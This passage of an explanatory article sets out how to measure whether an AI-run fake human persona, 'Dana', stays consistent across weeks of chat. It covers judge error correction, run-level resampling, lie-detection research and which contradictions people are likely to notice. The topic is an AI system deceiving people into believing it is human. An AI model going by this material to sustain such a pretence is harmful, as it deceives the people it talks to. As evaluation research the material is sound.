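where *n* is the number of items judged, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of compatible and contradictory items that people labelled. Suppose people labelled 500 compatible pairs and 40 contradictory ones to obtain Dana's error rates. With a small-sample adjustment, the 95% interval for her real contradictions then runs from 0 to about 34. Around 60% of the variance comes from the false positive rate and less than 1% from the sensitivity. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first and then concentrating on whichever kind of item reduces the uncertainty more. For Dana, that means compatible pairs.

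With only 34 flags, it is simpler to read them all. The correction is more useful when an evaluator has hundreds of runs and can't check every flag.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction fails as its denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, approaches zero, because small mistakes in the error rates then become large mistakes in the result. This denominator, called *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags contradictory and compatible items equally often. Dana's judge has a high *J* of 0.88, but her estimate is still imprecise because real contradictions are so rare.

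A judge's error rates also depend on whose text it judges. Fiedler found that Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 when judging Qwen 2.5 7B on biology exam questions, but only 0.09 when judging Gemma 3 12B. An evaluator who applied the same error rates to both models could confidently conclude that the worse one was better. Anyone comparing two versions of Dana should therefore measure the judge's errors on each.

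### Counting runs instead of pairs

The interval from 0 to 34 is still too narrow because the formula treats the 1,128 pairs as independent. Each of Dana's 48 claims appears in 47 pairs, so one misread claim can produce several false flags, and one slip can produce several real contradictions.

The claims aren't independent either. One bad summary can affect many of them, and a match who asks many questions can draw out more errors than a quiet one. Since nearly everything within a run can affect everything else, the evaluator should repeat the whole run and measure how much the results vary.

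Suppose ten runs of Dana contain 5, 8, 9, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 19 and 23 contradictory pairs after people have checked the flags. The average is 13, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 17. Treating all 11,280 pairs as independent would give an interval from 11 to 15, little more than half as wide. A single run gives no information about the variation between runs, however many pairs it contains.

For more complicated scores, the evaluator can use a *bootstrap*, which draws runs at random with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times. Fiedler advises resampling the unit that matches the design of the test, which for Dana is the run. Kim and colleagues likewise resampled whole personas, but only three times, whereas a bootstrap normally uses at least a thousand samples. One of their 95% intervals for retest consistency is −0.03 to 0.14, although retest consistency is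 a share and can't be negative.

Repeated runs of Dana also measure only how well the system maintains Dana. A developer who wants to know how well it maintains invented people in general needs to run several personas, each several times.

### Are liars less consistent?

Around 2000, the psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall proposed an explanation for why liars can be as consistent as truth-tellers, or more so, in repeated interviews. Liars expect inconsistency to give them away, so they try to repeat what they said before. Truth-tellers reconstruct the event from memory each time, forgetting some details and adding others. This is a reason to doubt the common belief that a changing story is a sign of lying.

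*The Inconsistent Suspect* (Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag, 2014) reviews this research and distinguishes consistency within one statement, between one person's statements, between different people's statements, and between a statement and other evidence. Comparing a suspect's statements over time was a weak way to recognise liars. Conflicts with independent evidence were more informative, especially when the interviewer withheld the evidence until the suspect had given an account.

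Detecting lies also depends on the questions asked. In *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009), Vrij and colleagues separately interviewed pairs of people who had eaten lunch together or only pretended to. The liars' answers matched well on questions they could expect, but less well when they had to describe or draw the restaurant's layout. Using the unexpected questions, the researchers could classify up to 80% of participants correctly. In *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), Luke cautions that small samples and selective publication have probably exaggerated many reported signs of deception.

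These studies mostly involve people lying about a single event, so they are only a rough guide to an invented life. A language model has no experience to reconstruct and no fear of exposure. It may repeat an answer because the earlier one is still in its context window. It can also make mistakes that truthful people almost never make, such as moving a year of birth by half a century. A count of contradictions gives this error the same weight as uncertainty about whether a move happened in 2015 or 2016. An evaluator should therefore consider how often real people make each kind of mistake, as well as how many Dana makes.

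### Whether coherence predicts being believed

There is good reason to treat coherence as a necessary capability. Dana can't pass as a real nurse for long if she keeps changing her age and her brother's name and somebody compares everything she has said. A developer can therefore use a low score as evidence that the model can't keep up an identity under close scrutiny without human help, even if nobody has yet measured how contradictions affect trust.

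But many people never make that comparison. Participants in the week-long WhatsApp study excused forgotten names, and more than a third of the responses collected for *RealityTest* included no attempt to test for AI. A match also sees only part of Dana's record. Her 16 checkable claims in the messaging app make 120 pairs, or 11% of all the pairs. If her 13 real contradictions were spread evenly across the pairs, a match could see only one or two of them, and fewer if she made some of the claims to other matches.

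A low coherence score is therefore no assurance that Dana is harmless, and a high one doesn't show that people will trust her.

The studies described so far don't settle how strongly coherence affects belief. Gressel and colleagues measured trust without scoring coherence. Kim and colleagues did score coherence, but they didn't ask anyone whether the personas seemed real. Comparing contradictions with trust in existing conversations could mislead, because people who trust a partner keep talking, which gives the partner more chances to contradict itself, so the most trusted personas might have the most contradictions. A better study would randomly assign participants to more and less consistent partners, count only the contradictions participants could see, and record when participants became suspicious. It would need the same ethical safeguards as the WhatsApp study.

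### What a report should state

Scores for different kinds of consistency should stay separate. Kim and colleagues also combine their three scores into one, the area of a triangle plotted from them. Calculated from the group averages, this combined score is almost the same for Descriptive Persona and Human Simulacra, at 0.57 and 0.56 of the maximum. But when questions were repeated, Descriptive Persona changed about one answer in 50, while Human Simulacra changed about one in six.

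For Dana, a report should include at least the following:

| Item | What to report for Dana |
|---|---|
| Separate scores | 34 flagged pairs out of 1,128, about 13 of them real after correction; 70% recall after 21 days; half of her distinctive probe answers left in week four; cross-account agreement of 0.75 |
| Human baseline | 0.90 for internal consistency in the 50-question interview, where Dana scored 0.85; no baseline yet for four weeks of chat |
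| No-persona baseline | 0.4 agreement with Dana's original probe answers |
| Duration | 28 days on three accounts, with the number of messages on each |
| Number of runs | One for the claim record and ten for the survival curve, including the two that stopped early |
| Judge error | 90% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate, with the number of hand-labelled pairs behind each and the agreement between the people who labelled them |

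The report should also name the exact version of the judge and include its instructions. If either changes, the evaluator has to measure the error rates again before comparing new scores with old ones.
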